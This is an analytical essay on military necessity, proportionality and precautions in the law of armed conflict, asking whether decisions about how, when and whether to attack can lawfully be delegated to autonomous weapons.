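# Delegating how, when and whether to attack: military necessity and autonomous targeting decisions

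## What remains to be decided about a lawful target

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against and which weapon or other response to use. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on some people and objects and sets conditions for attacking the rest. Weapons that find and strike targets on their own have existed for decades, and much of the debate about them concerns whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, or a tank from a tractor. Even if a machine never made that kind of mistake, someone would still have to decide whether, when and how to attack the tank.

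### The rules on attacks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote this body of law. Its *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977) is the text of the treaty that contains most of the rules on attacks. The United States has never ratified the treaty, though American military manuals contain most of the same duties. The basic rule, in Article 48, is that the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

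Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object's status can therefore change. The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective during that use and a civilian object again afterwards. A tank or a military radar has a much more stable status because it contributes to military action by its nature.

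Lawful targets also include enemy combatants, unless they have surrendered or are wounded and helpless, and civilians, for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. When there is doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian and that a house or a school is not in military use. But in a reservation printed in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the United States denies that customary law contains any such presumption, arguing that one might demand more certainty than combat allows.

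Article 49 defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Even when the target is lawful, two further sets of rules govern attacks. The proportionality rule bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A strike on a lawful target can therefore be unlawful, as the ICRC also notes in its online casebook. The treaty provides no scale for comparing civilian harm with military advantage.

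The other set is the precautions in attack, in Article 57. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics with the aim of avoiding or at least minimising civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule that out. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty can apply even after a weapon has been launched. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) retells a story from an April 1999 NATO press briefing about a pilot who noticed a church close by after launching a weapon at an enemy radar. He steered the weapon away and let it explode in the woods.

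### A launcher beside a market

Suppose an enemy air-defence launcher, a vehicle that fires missiles at aircraft, is parked beside a busy market, and its crew may soon drive it away. The commander can bomb it, hit it with a munition that carries much less explosive, or jam its radar or radio links with interference so that it cannot work.

The launcher is a military objective, but the market is not. The enemy should not have parked the launcher there. Article 58 requires defenders to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and Article 51 forbids them to use civilians as a shield. But Article 51 also says that a defender's breach does not release the attacker from its own duties towards civilians such as the shoppers.

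All this establishes what the commander may attack, but the rules only prohibit attacks or set conditions on them. None obliges anyone to attack a military objective, so the commander still has to decide whether to attack. That decision depends on how much the launcher's loss would help the operation, and on military necessity, the principle that permits the force needed to defeat the enemy where no other rule forbids it. It also depends on what else the commander could attack. If striking a different objective would bring a similar advantage, Article 57 requires the commander to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Quéguiner gives the example of a telephone exchange in a town and the transmission lines that serve it far from any houses. If disabling either would be enough, the attacker must choose the lines.

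How to attack covers the choice of weapon, the direction it comes from and the point it strikes. Quéguiner notes that during the 1991 Gulf war, pilots were advised to attack bridges in towns along their length, so that a bomb falling short or long would land in the river and not on housing. The ICRC's casebook also considers the need to save certain weapons for later targets that are militarily more important or more dangerous to civilians, so the commander may be unable to spare the best munition for the launcher.

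The law treats the timing of an attack as a precaution in its own right. In the Second World War the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries on days and at hours when the workers were away. American forces in Iraq in 2003 tried, where they could, to strike urban targets at night, when the streets were empty. At the market, the same reasoning favours waiting until the stalls close, but the launcher is mobile and could leave before then.

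The decisions about how, when and whether to attack depend on each other. A large bomb might be excessive at noon when a small munition would not be, and the same bomb might be acceptable at midnight. A commander therefore cannot first decide whether to attack and then leave the method and timing to somebody else as technicalities, because approving an attack always means approving some method at some time.

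The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that jamming is aimed at a capacity, such as the ability to navigate or communicate, and not necessarily at the vehicle. It also often works over a whole area. Jamming that breaks nothing is hard to describe as an act of violence, so it is doubtful that the rules on "attacks" apply to it. The general duty of constant care for civilians probably still applies, since Quéguiner reads it as covering all military operations. The choice of method may therefore change which rules the commander has to satisfy.

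### Where staffs take the decisions today

Large armed forces spread these decisions over a staff process. No procedure is common to all states, but the American one is public and well documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase cycle. Two military lawyers, Cherry and Johnson, go through this cycle in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* to see where an autonomous weapon would fit.

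The cycle starts with the commander's aims. Nobody can judge what destroying one launcher would be worth until the commander has said what the operation is for, such as opening a safe route for aircraft. The rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how a force may fight, also shape this phase. They are usually stricter than the law, and for an autonomous weapon they could restrict the types of target, the area, the time on station and the munitions.

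In the next step, target development, analysts study the enemy's air defences as a system, pick out the parts whose loss would serve the aims, and check each candidate against the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance. A validated target goes onto either the joint target list, which carries no restrictions on engagement, or a restricted list that records what forces may not do to it. Listing a target is a provisional decision on whether to attack it. That decision already involves matters that have little to do with the target's legal status, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for special caution where a strike could have political or diplomatic repercussions.

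The question of how to attack belongs mainly to the third phase, capabilities analysis. Specialists compare the available weapons and work out what each would do to the target, a process known as weaponeering. They also estimate the civilian harm expected from each option. These estimates hold only under the assumed conditions, so specialists must redo them if conditions at the market change.

In phase four, the commander approves the planned strike, rejects it or approves it with changes. Cherry and Johnson place the proportionality judgement at this stage. The commander's decision is the firm answer to "whether" to attack, and approving a particular weapon against a particular target also confirms "how".

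In phase five, the units that carry out the mission make most of the decisions about when to attack. Some planned targets have a fixed time. Others are on call, meaning the force has prepared the strike and is waiting for the right moment to carry it out. The crews must keep checking that the earlier judgements still hold. The sixth phase, combat assessment, is an evaluation of whether the action worked, and its findings reopen the question of whether to attack, this time with a second strike. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

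A launcher that turns up unannounced does not fit this orderly process. Doctrine calls it a target of opportunity and provides a compressed routine for it: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the "target" step, staff must validate the target, choose a weapon and obtain approval before the vehicle moves. People seem to perform worse under this time pressure. Quéguiner cites a Human Rights Watch investigation of the 2003 Iraq war, which reported that the American assessment of civilian harm worked rather well for targets planned in advance but much less well for emerging ones, because there was no time for a precise enough estimate. Delegation means handing a decision to a machine in advance, so that no person takes it in the individual case. Because speed is one of its main attractions, the temptation to delegate will be greatest for these emerging targets, which the staff process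 handles worst.

### What a machine can hold

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both define an autonomous weapon system as, roughly, a weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once activated. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, a general pattern such as the shape or radar signal of a type of vehicle.

The definition is broad enough to include landmines, and Lundgren and Wood complain that it covers too many different things to be of much use on its own. But narrower definitions have problems too. Britain used to reserve the term for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had none. China proposed in 2018 that the term should include only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. The broad definition is better for the question of delegation, since even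 a crude machine can take a decision away from humans.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, methods or times to a person, who decides, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. A weapon is also not autonomous in that sense merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

These definitions all depend on who selects the target, so they leave out much about the decisions of how, when and whether to attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, in the 2017 version that Cherry and Johnson quote, counts a weapon as only semi-autonomous if a person picks the target, even if the machine controls the "timing of when to fire". A weapon can therefore have full control over when to attack without being autonomous under the American definition. Identifying which of the three decisions each system makes is more informative.

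| System | Whether | How | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | A person, who picks the target | A person, except for the missile's own steering | A person, who fires |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | A person, for a whole class of threats in advance | Fixed by the design | The machine |
| Loitering munition | The machine, within a class and an area that a person sets | Fixed at launch | The machine |

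Homing weapons are the oldest of the three. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, traces American homing weapons back to an air-dropped torpedo of 1943 that detected the sound of German submarines and steered towards it. A modern heat-seeking missile works on the same principle, and the person who fires it has already made the important decisions.

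A close-in gun is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, and it has to fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The crew therefore decides beforehand that it should shoot at anything that flies like an attacking missile. This leaves little to decide about whether to attack, because nobody would choose to let the missile hit, but some need for judgement remains. CNAS observes that for Aegis and Patriot, larger air-defence systems with similar automatic modes, the ability to return quickly to human control matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

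Some weapons fall between the gun and the loitering munition. The American CBU-105, used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, flies to a group of vehicles that a person has chosen and releases 40 small charges, each of which finds an armoured vehicle for itself. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, but the ICRC lists such sensor-fused munitions among autonomous weapons. People have so far mostly decided how to attack, but CNAS expects weapons that share information and coordinate their strikes after launch, and these would make some of those decisions themselves.

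Loitering munitions take over the most decisions about how, when and whether to attack. A loitering munition circles over an area, looks for objects that match its target profile, and dives when it finds one. After the 1991 Gulf war, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to hunt missile launchers whose crews fired and then hid. It could fly up to 70 miles out and search an area of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon declined to field it because the risk of striking the wrong thing seemed too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link to a human operator would have addressed this concern, but it would have added cost and a weakness the enemy could exploit.

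The ICRC holds, though not everyone agrees, that each strike by such a weapon is a separate attack that begins at activation. On this view, the person who activates the weapon must already have judged every strike that could follow. Whether the law requires a person to make that judgement at all is disputed. Armed forces mostly avoid the difficulty at present because they generally use autonomous weapons where there are no civilians. The difficulty remains in the case of the launcher beside the market, because a loitering munition that found the launcher would have recognised its target correctly, but the officer who sent the munition up might not have known about the market.

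## How military necessity is judged

An officer who deploys a loitering munition has decided in advance that destroying a launcher is worth an attack. Military necessity is the legal principle most directly relevant to whether that decision is right. It predates nearly all the detailed rules on attacks, and lawyers still disagree about how much it adds to them.

### From the Lieber Code to today's manuals

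The modern definition of military necessity comes from the American Civil War. Francis Lieber, a scholar in New York, drafted a code of conduct for the Union army while its generals disagreed about how harshly to treat Southern civilians. General George McClellan wanted to leave civilians and their property alone. General John Pope favoured harsher measures and, according to Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026), believed that military necessity justified them.

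Under Article 14 of the *Lieber Code* (1863), a measure counts as military necessity only if it is "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and lawful under the laws and customs of war. The second condition matters because Article 5 puts saving the country above all other considerations, which a general like Pope could have read as permission for anything. Article 16 lists what necessity never covers, including cruelty, torture to extract confessions, poison and the wanton devastation of a district.

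In 1863, Lieber let an army starve unarmed enemies to hasten their surrender, and let besiegers drive back civilians whom a starving town had expelled. Additional Protocol I now bans starving civilians as a method of warfare. Lieber's definition of military necessity is still compatible with that ban, because under it what is lawful depends on the other rules of law.

An American military tribunal at Nuremberg considered the principle in 1948, when it judged Wilhelm List and other German generals for killing hostages and destroying villages in occupied territory. The generals pleaded military necessity. The tribunal's answer, reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), was that necessity allows a belligerent, subject to the laws of war, to use "any amount and kind of force" to make the enemy submit with the least expenditure of time, life and money.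 The tribunal held that necessity does not excuse breaking a rule, even if keeping the rule means losing the war. It therefore rejected *Kriegsraeson*, a German doctrine under which military needs override the laws of war.

Modern manuals keep the same structure but change the wording. The British manual of 2004, quoted in the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), permits "only that degree and kind of force" required to make the enemy submit as early as possible and with minimum loss of life and resources. The ICRC cites similar definitions from NATO and from American, French, German and Swiss manuals. The older phrase "any amount" suggests that necessity permits force until another rule forbids it, whereas "only that degree" suggests that necessity itself limits force. The legal dispute over whether soldiers must spare enemy fighters is largely about which reading is correct.

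### Permission, limit and premise

People use "military necessity" to mean at least three different things, and arguments about it often go wrong because the speakers don't mean the same one.

Military necessity is the law's reason for permitting wartime killing and destruction that would be criminal in peacetime. Shany stresses in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that this permission is not an order.

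Necessity also sets a limit that, at the very least, excludes violence with no military purpose. The Nuremberg tribunal required "some reasonable connection" between destroying property and overcoming the enemy's forces. Destroying a launcher that threatens aircraft easily meets that requirement. Destroying the market to punish the town for sheltering the launcher does not, and neither does hitting a launcher the enemy has abandoned as scrap.

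Finally, most of the detailed rules already take necessity into account, because the states that negotiated them weighed military needs against humanitarian ones. The definition of a military objective and the proportionality rule, for instance, both refer to military advantage. A few rules contain an explicit exception for necessity. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for example, forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. Where a rule has no such exception, a commander cannot add one. In the launcher case, the commander can therefore count the importance of the air campaign as military advantage, but cannot invoke it again to justify an excessive number of deaths in the market.

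The American lawyer Michael Schmitt, a leading writer on targeting, goes furthest in treating necessity as a premise of the rules. He argues that the drafters balanced necessity against humanity when they wrote them, so necessity places no further restriction on an attack that satisfies them all. The ICRC agrees that necessity cannot override a specific rule but thinks it still guides decisions the rules leave open, such as how much force to use against a lawful target. On either view, a lawful attack can be a bad idea. Schmitt and the ICRC disagree about whether a needlessly destructive attack on a lawful target could be illegal even if it breaks no specific rule.

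### What a commander has to ask

An attack can be necessary only for some purpose, so the commander must begin by identifying that purpose. Suppose transport aircraft are due to fly past the town on Thursday night and the launcher could shoot them down. If the flight is cancelled, the launcher is still a military objective, but protecting the aircraft is no longer a reason to destroy it. There may still be another reason, such as wearing down the enemy's air defences over the coming month, but it would justify less urgency and probably less risk to the market.

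Military necessity also depends on how much the attack would add to the operation. Destroying the launcher might open the route, or it might change nothing because two more launchers cover the same stretch of sky. In that case, attacking all three could be worthwhile even though attacking one is not. The attack's contribution is the difference between how the operation would go with it and without it. The number of vehicles destroyed is a poor measure of that difference, and an aircraft's crew or a drone's operator can rarely see the difference from where they sit.

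The commander also has to compare the attack with the alternatives. For the launcher, these include jamming, a smaller munition, a later strike and a different flight path. The commander can also change the plan and accept a lesser result, so a measure is not necessary merely because the current plan would fail without it. General List complained that he had too few troops to control the Balkans, and the High Command told him to make up the shortage with terror. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the tribunal accepted that he might have lacked the means to pacify the country lawfully, but held that he could then limit his operations or withdraw.

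All these answers depend on what the commander knows. The last sighting of the launcher may be an hour old, and the flight path may depend on a weather report. One alternative may be to have a drone look at the square again before anyone fires, but the launcher could move in the meantime. There is no general rule for how long to keep looking, and two competent officers could reasonably stop at different points.

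### The Rendulic rule

Courts judge commanders' decisions afterwards, when more is known than the commanders knew at the time. The leading case comes from the same Nuremberg trial. In the autumn of 1944 General Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army in Lapland. Finland had made a separate peace with the Soviet Union and demanded that the Germans leave within fourteen days, which was impossible. Part of the army had to retreat about 1,000 kilometres over very poor roads. In October Germany recalled the army's four best mountain divisions, cutting its strength by about half.

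Rendulic expected Soviet troops to pursue him overland and make landings behind his lines. Cold weather and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. His army moved the population out of Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, and destroyed villages, isolated houses, roads, bridges and ports so that Soviet troops could not use them. The Soviet forces did not follow as far as he had feared.

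The tribunal acknowledged that, in retrospect, the evidence could well show that the destruction had been unnecessary, but it acquitted Rendulic on this charge while convicting him on others. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's account, the tribunal reasoned that the conditions "as they appeared to the defendant at the time" allowed him to conclude honestly that military necessity was urgent. Under what lawyers call the Rendulic rule, a court must judge a commander's decision on the situation as the commander saw it, without hindsight.

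A commander's honesty alone is probably not enough. The tribunal also expected the commander to have considered "all the factors and existing possibilities", and later courts have made the standard more objective. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. An officer whose belief is sincere but unreasonable does not meet this "reasonable commander" standard.

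Ignorance is also a poor defence. The Nuremberg judges rejected the generals' plea that they had not read reports sent to their headquarters, and held that a commander who receives an inadequate report must ask for a better one. They were discussing atrocities in occupied territory, but their reasoning also applies to the duty to verify a target. Two commanders might strike the launcher and kill the same number of shoppers. The one who had a recent image of an empty square, where the market then opened unexpectedly, has a good claim to protection under the rule, but the one who had the market's opening hours on file and never looked does not.

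The standard matters in current doctrine because modern fighting is fast. When the Department of Defense updated its *Law of War Manual* in July 2023, it affirmed that commanders may act at "the speed of relevance", even in high-intensity conflicts, on good-faith assessments of the information available at the time. This protects an officer who has only thirty seconds to decide. But if the force could have given that officer ten minutes, its choice not to do so deserves the same scrutiny as the officer's decision.

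The tribunal said expressly that it did not need to decide whether the destruction of Finnmark had really been necessary. It was deciding whether Rendulic was a criminal, and he could be acquitted even if his decision had been a disastrous mistake. Armed forces that want good decisions therefore have to require more than the Rendulic rule does.

### Must an attacker spare enemy fighters?

The sharpest legal dispute about necessity is whether the law requires an attacker to put enemy fighters, such as the launcher's crew, out of action without killing them when that is possible.

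In section IX of *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the ICRC holds that the force used against people who may lawfully be attacked must not exceed what is "actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose in the prevailing circumstances. It argues that the treaties do not protect enemy fighters from attack, but that this does not mean they may be killed regardless of circumstances. The ICRC fills this gap in the treaties with the principles of necessity and humanity.

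The ICRC gives the example of an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an attacking air force by phone. This civilian is probably taking a direct part in the fighting and so may be attacked. But if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest the civilian without extra danger to themselves or anyone else. The ICRC reasons in the same way about an insurgent commander who puts aside his weapons to visit relatives in government territory. It concedes that in large battles between organised armies, the principle is unlikely to add anything to the specific rules.

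The Israeli Supreme Court had reached a similar position in 2006, in a case about targeted killings. It held that forces may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use less harmful means. It also accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible, too dangerous for the soldiers or more dangerous to bystanders than a strike. The case arose largely from occupied territory, where an army has a far better chance of arresting someone than across a front line.

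Two law professors have argued for restraint. Gabriella Blum, in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010), proposed reinterpreting the law so that, whenever feasible, forces would capture or disable enemy soldiers instead of killing them. Ryan Goodman, in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), argued that existing law already contains a narrow duty of this kind. He relied mainly on the ban on superfluous injury, the rules protecting people who are out of the fight, and the drafting history of the 1977 Protocol. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 also supports restraint, since it treats disabling the greatest possible number of enemy soldiers as enough.

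W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings, criticized section IX in an article subtitled *No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect* (2010). He objected that it applied policing standards to war and that state practice did not support it. Schmitt replied to Goodman in *Wound, Capture, or Kill* (2013), arguing that the law already limits killing by protecting fighters who surrender, are incapacitated or have fallen into enemy hands. In his view, that rule protects an enemy who is truly at the attacker's mercy, so Goodman's most persuasive cases do not require a further duty to use the least harmful means.

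The experts whom the ICRC consulted never agreed on what restraints apply to force in direct attack. Melzer's *Summary Report* (2008) covers a separate session on the question at their February 2008 meeting. Their positions were closer than the tone of the published exchange suggests. According to the ICRC, some held that soldiers may kill only where capture is impossible, while others denied any duty to capture. But nobody claimed that soldiers must take greater risks to save an enemy fighter, or that they may kill one where there is manifestly no military need.

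Opponents of a general duty to use the least harmful means have the stronger argument about what the law currently requires. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* is not a treaty, and Blum presented much of her proposal as reform. A narrow ban on manifestly pointless killing is much easier to defend, and armed forces are free to adopt stricter orders than the law requires.

This debate may matter little for the launcher, because the vehicle is an object and the ICRC's principle concerns people. An attacker far from enemy territory also has no realistic way to arrest the crew. But jamming would spare them, so a commander who accepted a strict duty of restraint would have to consider whether it would work as well as a bomb. On Schmitt's view, the commander would have to make that comparison only for the sake of the civilians in the market. The duty to those civilians applies whichever view about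 fighters is correct.

### Comparing the harm with the alternatives

Philosophers have had to define "necessary" more precisely. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) starts with the familiar idea that harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert a threat by doing less harm. Killing an attacker is unnecessary, for example, if breaking her leg would stop her.

Lazar then revises this definition. Harm to bystanders should count, and count for more than the same harm to the attacker. The judgement must also rest on the evidence available to a reasonable person. By this standard, a defender who shoots an attacker, unaware that a hidden button would have raised a barrier between them, has not acted unnecessarily. This is close to the Rendulic rule, but Lazar's argument for it is different. In almost every real case, an all-knowing defender could have used some less lethal option,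 so a standard based on all the facts would rule out nearly all lethal defence.

The definition of necessity is hardest to repair when the options are not equally likely to work. Suppose disarming the attacker has a 0.5 chance of success and shooting her has a 0.9 chance. A rule that always required the less harmful option would ignore the defender's life. But if the defender could always choose the option most likely to succeed, he could kill for a tiny increase in the chance of success, say from 0.85 to 0.9. Lazar finds no threshold that avoids both problems. The defender has to compare the options in pairs and ask whether the extra harm one option risks is justified by the extra harm it is likely to prevent.

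In the simplest version, let H be the harm an option inflicts and A the harm it averts, with each weighted morally and adjusted for probability. A more harmful option 2 survives comparison with option 1 only if

H₂ − H₁ ≤ A₂ − A₁.

In one of Lazar's examples, option 1 inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while option 2 inflicts 15 and averts 14. Option 2 fails the necessity test because the five extra units of harm it inflicts avert only four more.

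The same reasoning can be applied to the launcher with invented numbers. A large bomb has a 0.9 chance of destroying it and is expected to kill 6 civilians. A small munition has a 0.7 chance and is expected to kill 1. Let V be the target weight, the value of neutralising the launcher measured in expected civilian deaths. The law sets no such number, and "excessive" in the proportionality rule does not simply mean "greater than", but the arithmetic illustrates the comparison.

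If V is 10, the bomb's expected benefit is 0.9 × 10 = 9. That exceeds 6, so the bomb looks acceptable compared with doing nothing. Compared with the small munition, however, it adds only 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of benefit for 5 more deaths, so it fails. It would pass only if 0.2V were at least 5, which requires a target weight of at least 25. An attack can therefore be proportionate but unnecessary, because proportionality compares it only with not attacking, while necessity also compares it with the other available attacks.

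Article 57's rule on choosing between objectives is a narrower version of this comparison, limited to objectives that offer a similar military advantage. Lazar points out that this wording doesn't remove the difficulty, since someone still has to decide how close two advantages must be to count as similar.

Lazar adds that in war, necessity has to be judged for the campaign as well as for each individual. He imagines three defenders who could each kill their own attacker, or could work together and subdue all three without killing anyone. Each might be justified in shooting if he cannot count on the others, yet as a group they would have caused three unnecessary deaths. Lazar argues that if every strike in a campaign is proportionate, the campaign is too, but that the same is not true of necessity. Two units might each attack a different launcher to open the same route when one attack would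 have been enough. Both units may have reasoned well, and the fault would lie with whoever should have coordinated them. Better judgement by a single unit or weapon would not reveal that fault.

Lazar's theory is difficult to carry over to law in full. His defender faces an unjustified threat, so soldiers fighting for an unjust cause would almost never pass the test. The law of armed conflict, however, applies equally to both sides, because neither will admit to being the aggressor. His account is still useful for laying out the comparison, but it does not tell a commander how much weight to give each part, and he says himself that such precise numbers are never available in practice.

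### Do new weapons enlarge what counts as necessary?

If necessity depends on the available alternatives, a new weapon can change what is necessary without anyone changing the law. Kerr and Szilagyi argue in *Asleep at the Switch* (2016) that when a technology makes more things possible, people tend to see more things as necessary, and that autonomous weapons would become a "force multiplier of military necessity". In *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies* (2018), they call this effect a "normative pull" and conclude that it increases the amount of destructive force the law permits.

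Part of this is logically correct. An attack with no prospect of success serves no purpose, so it cannot be necessary. If the launcher is so deep in defended territory that no aircraft can reach it, an attack by aircraft fails this test. A loitering munition that can reach the launcher makes an attack useful, so necessity would permit more attacks.

Under Lazar's test, a new option can only make the existing ones harder to justify, because each must be compared with one more alternative. Once a commander has an accurate small munition, a large bomb may no longer be acceptable. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* applies this reasoning to capture. If robots replace soldiers, attempting capture no longer endangers anyone on the attacker's side, and most of the case for killing disappears. This argument has legal force only for those who accept some duty to capture, but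 it removes their opponents' best practical objection, the danger to troops. Whether robots therefore need not kill at all is a question about how to attack.

So the effect on the law could go either way, and the claim about "permissible" force is too strong as a general rule. It is more plausible as a claim about perception. Kerr's *Keep Killer Robots Fictional* predicts that even robots that comply with the law would multiply "perceived military needs" and so distort judgements of proportionality. An air force that has bought a thousand loitering munitions and planned its campaign around them will probably find reasons to use them, and its staff may stop asking whether the aircraft could fly another way.

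E-International Relations cites the submarine as a new technology that upset the older balance between chivalry, necessity and humanity. The London Protocol of 1936 required submarines, with narrow exceptions, to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do so lost its main advantage, concealment, and became easy to attack. Germany and the United States both waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War. Lin (2017) concludes that navies ignored humanitarian restrictions once these reduced combat effectiveness, and warns that weapons using artificial intelligence could have the same effect on the laws of war.

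But the rule remained in force. The main Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz had violated the Protocol, though it did not base his sentence on those violations, in part because the Americans had fought the same way in the Pacific. The submarine changed what navies were willing to do and what a court was willing to punish, but the sinkings were still unlawful. Kerr and Szilagyi are therefore most convincing on the pressure that a weapon puts on the people who judge necessity. A single historical case cannot show how strong that pressure would be with autonomous weapons. That would take evidence of how officers choose before and after they receive such a weapon.

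### Facts, forecasts and valuations

Judging necessity requires facts, forecasts and valuations, which can go wrong in different ways. Rendulic was right about the strength of his army but wrong in his forecast of what the Soviet forces would do. A fact can be checked at the time, given access and a good enough sensor. A forecast can be tested only later, and a fair test usually needs many similar forecasts. A valuation expresses how much something matters, so it cannot be checked against events. "Military advantage" combines a forecast of an attack's effect with a valuation of that effect's worth to the operation. The inputs for the launcher can be sorted as follows.

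| Input | Kind |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is an enemy launcher and stands at a known place | Fact |
| The market is open, and a certain number of people are near the launcher | Fact |
| These weapons, jammers and alternative flight paths are available now | Fact |
| The commander's orders give priority to opening the air route | Fact |
| The launcher will stay until the market closes | Forecast |
| Each weapon has a certain chance of disabling the launcher | Forecast |
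| Each option will probably kill or injure a certain number of civilians | Forecast |
| Losing the launcher will make the route safe, or the enemy will replace it in time | Forecast |
| Opening the route on Thursday is worth a certain risk to aircrew | Valuation |
| A higher chance of success is worth a certain increase in civilian deaths | Valuation |
| The crew's lives count for something, or for nothing, in choosing the method | Valuation |
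| The evidence is good enough to act on, given the cost of waiting | Valuation |

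## Whether the law lets a machine make the judgement

Even if a machine could judge every fact, forecast and valuation about the launcher as well as a good officer, an armed force would have to ask whether the law allows it to leave those judgements to the machine. The rules on attacks do not mention autonomous weapons, so lawyers argue from provisions that states negotiated in the 1970s with human attackers in mind, especially Article 57 on precautions.

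Both sides accept that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people are accountable for their use. They disagree about whether the person accountable for an attack must have personally judged it lawful or may rely on a machine to make that judgement.

### The ICRC's case against delegation

In a position paper that it reissued in March 2026, the ICRC argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that determination to a machine process. The argument has four premises:

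1. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so only human decisions and actions can put the law into effect.
2. The treaty addresses people. Article 57 places several of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
3. The judgements depend on context and values, and no formula fully captures them.
4. People remain accountable for these judgements.

This position allows machines to carry out technical tasks, provided that a person judges whether their work is good enough for the attack to be lawful. The ICRC does not conclude that every autonomous weapon is illegal. But it requires the person who activates one to make an advance judgement that holds across the weapon's whole area and for as long as it is active, and that allows for reasonably foreseeable changes.

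This test is demanding for an officer who wants to send a loitering munition after launchers. If the search area is empty desert, the officer can judge in advance that destroying any launcher there would be lawful. If the area includes the town, the officer has to consider strikes on launchers beside the market at noon or outside a hospital, and probably cannot approve them all. The officer would then have to shrink the area or use a weapon that leaves the choice of target to a person.

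Of the four premises, the wording of the treaty is the main legal ground, because the other three are weaker. The premise that states act through people does not rule out delegating judgements to machines, since a tax office also acts through people and can let software calculate most of its bills. Accountability does not rule it out either, since a commander can answer for a subordinate's judgement. The premise about context is strong against a simple target profile, but it depends partly on what machines can do and would weaken if they improved.

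### Does Article 57 require a human analyst?

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. On this view, the law allows a machine to do the analysis if it can do so at least as well as a person. Jensen would hold weapons to the "best application possible" of the rules rather than the "best application humanly possible".

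The treaty's drafting history is part of the evidence. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland complained that the phrase "those who plan or decide" could burden junior officers with a responsibility that belonged to higher ranks. It said it would read the duties as binding only the high command. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden raised similar concerns. But a large majority wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make very serious decisions.

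The delegations were therefore arguing about rank, so they probably didn't choose the phrase to exclude machines. That doesn't show they would have accepted a machine as the planner, though. They all seem to have assumed that the planner was a person.

The treaty's text gives some support to each side. The duties to verify the target, choose the method with care and refrain from excessive attacks all fall on "those who plan or decide". The treaty does not specify who must call off an attack. It provides only that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful, and that wording does not rule out an automatic abort. The proportionality rule favours the ICRC because it compares the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause with the advantage "anticipated". Somebody has to form those expectations before deciding to launch, and a calculation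 the weapon makes an hour later cannot supply them.

Jensen also relies on how air forces already work, using an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot attacks in weather too poor to see the target. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb steers itself. The pilot does no legal analysis. The example shows that the person who delivers a weapon may rely on other people and on machines. But the air force's staff still made the legal judgement between them, before the flight and for a known target.

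Jensen accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines in 2020 lacked humanlike judgement. Whether a particular system can apply the rules would be a question for weapons review, the legal check that states carry out before they field a weapon. Jensen's position therefore depends on what a reviewer can establish. A reviewer can test whether a system finds launchers, but testing its proportionality judgements would require examples with known right answers. Jensen quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that such precise answers can exist. Venkatasubramanian suggests that the legal terms may be vague by design, so that others can contest a decision later and the commander has to defend it.

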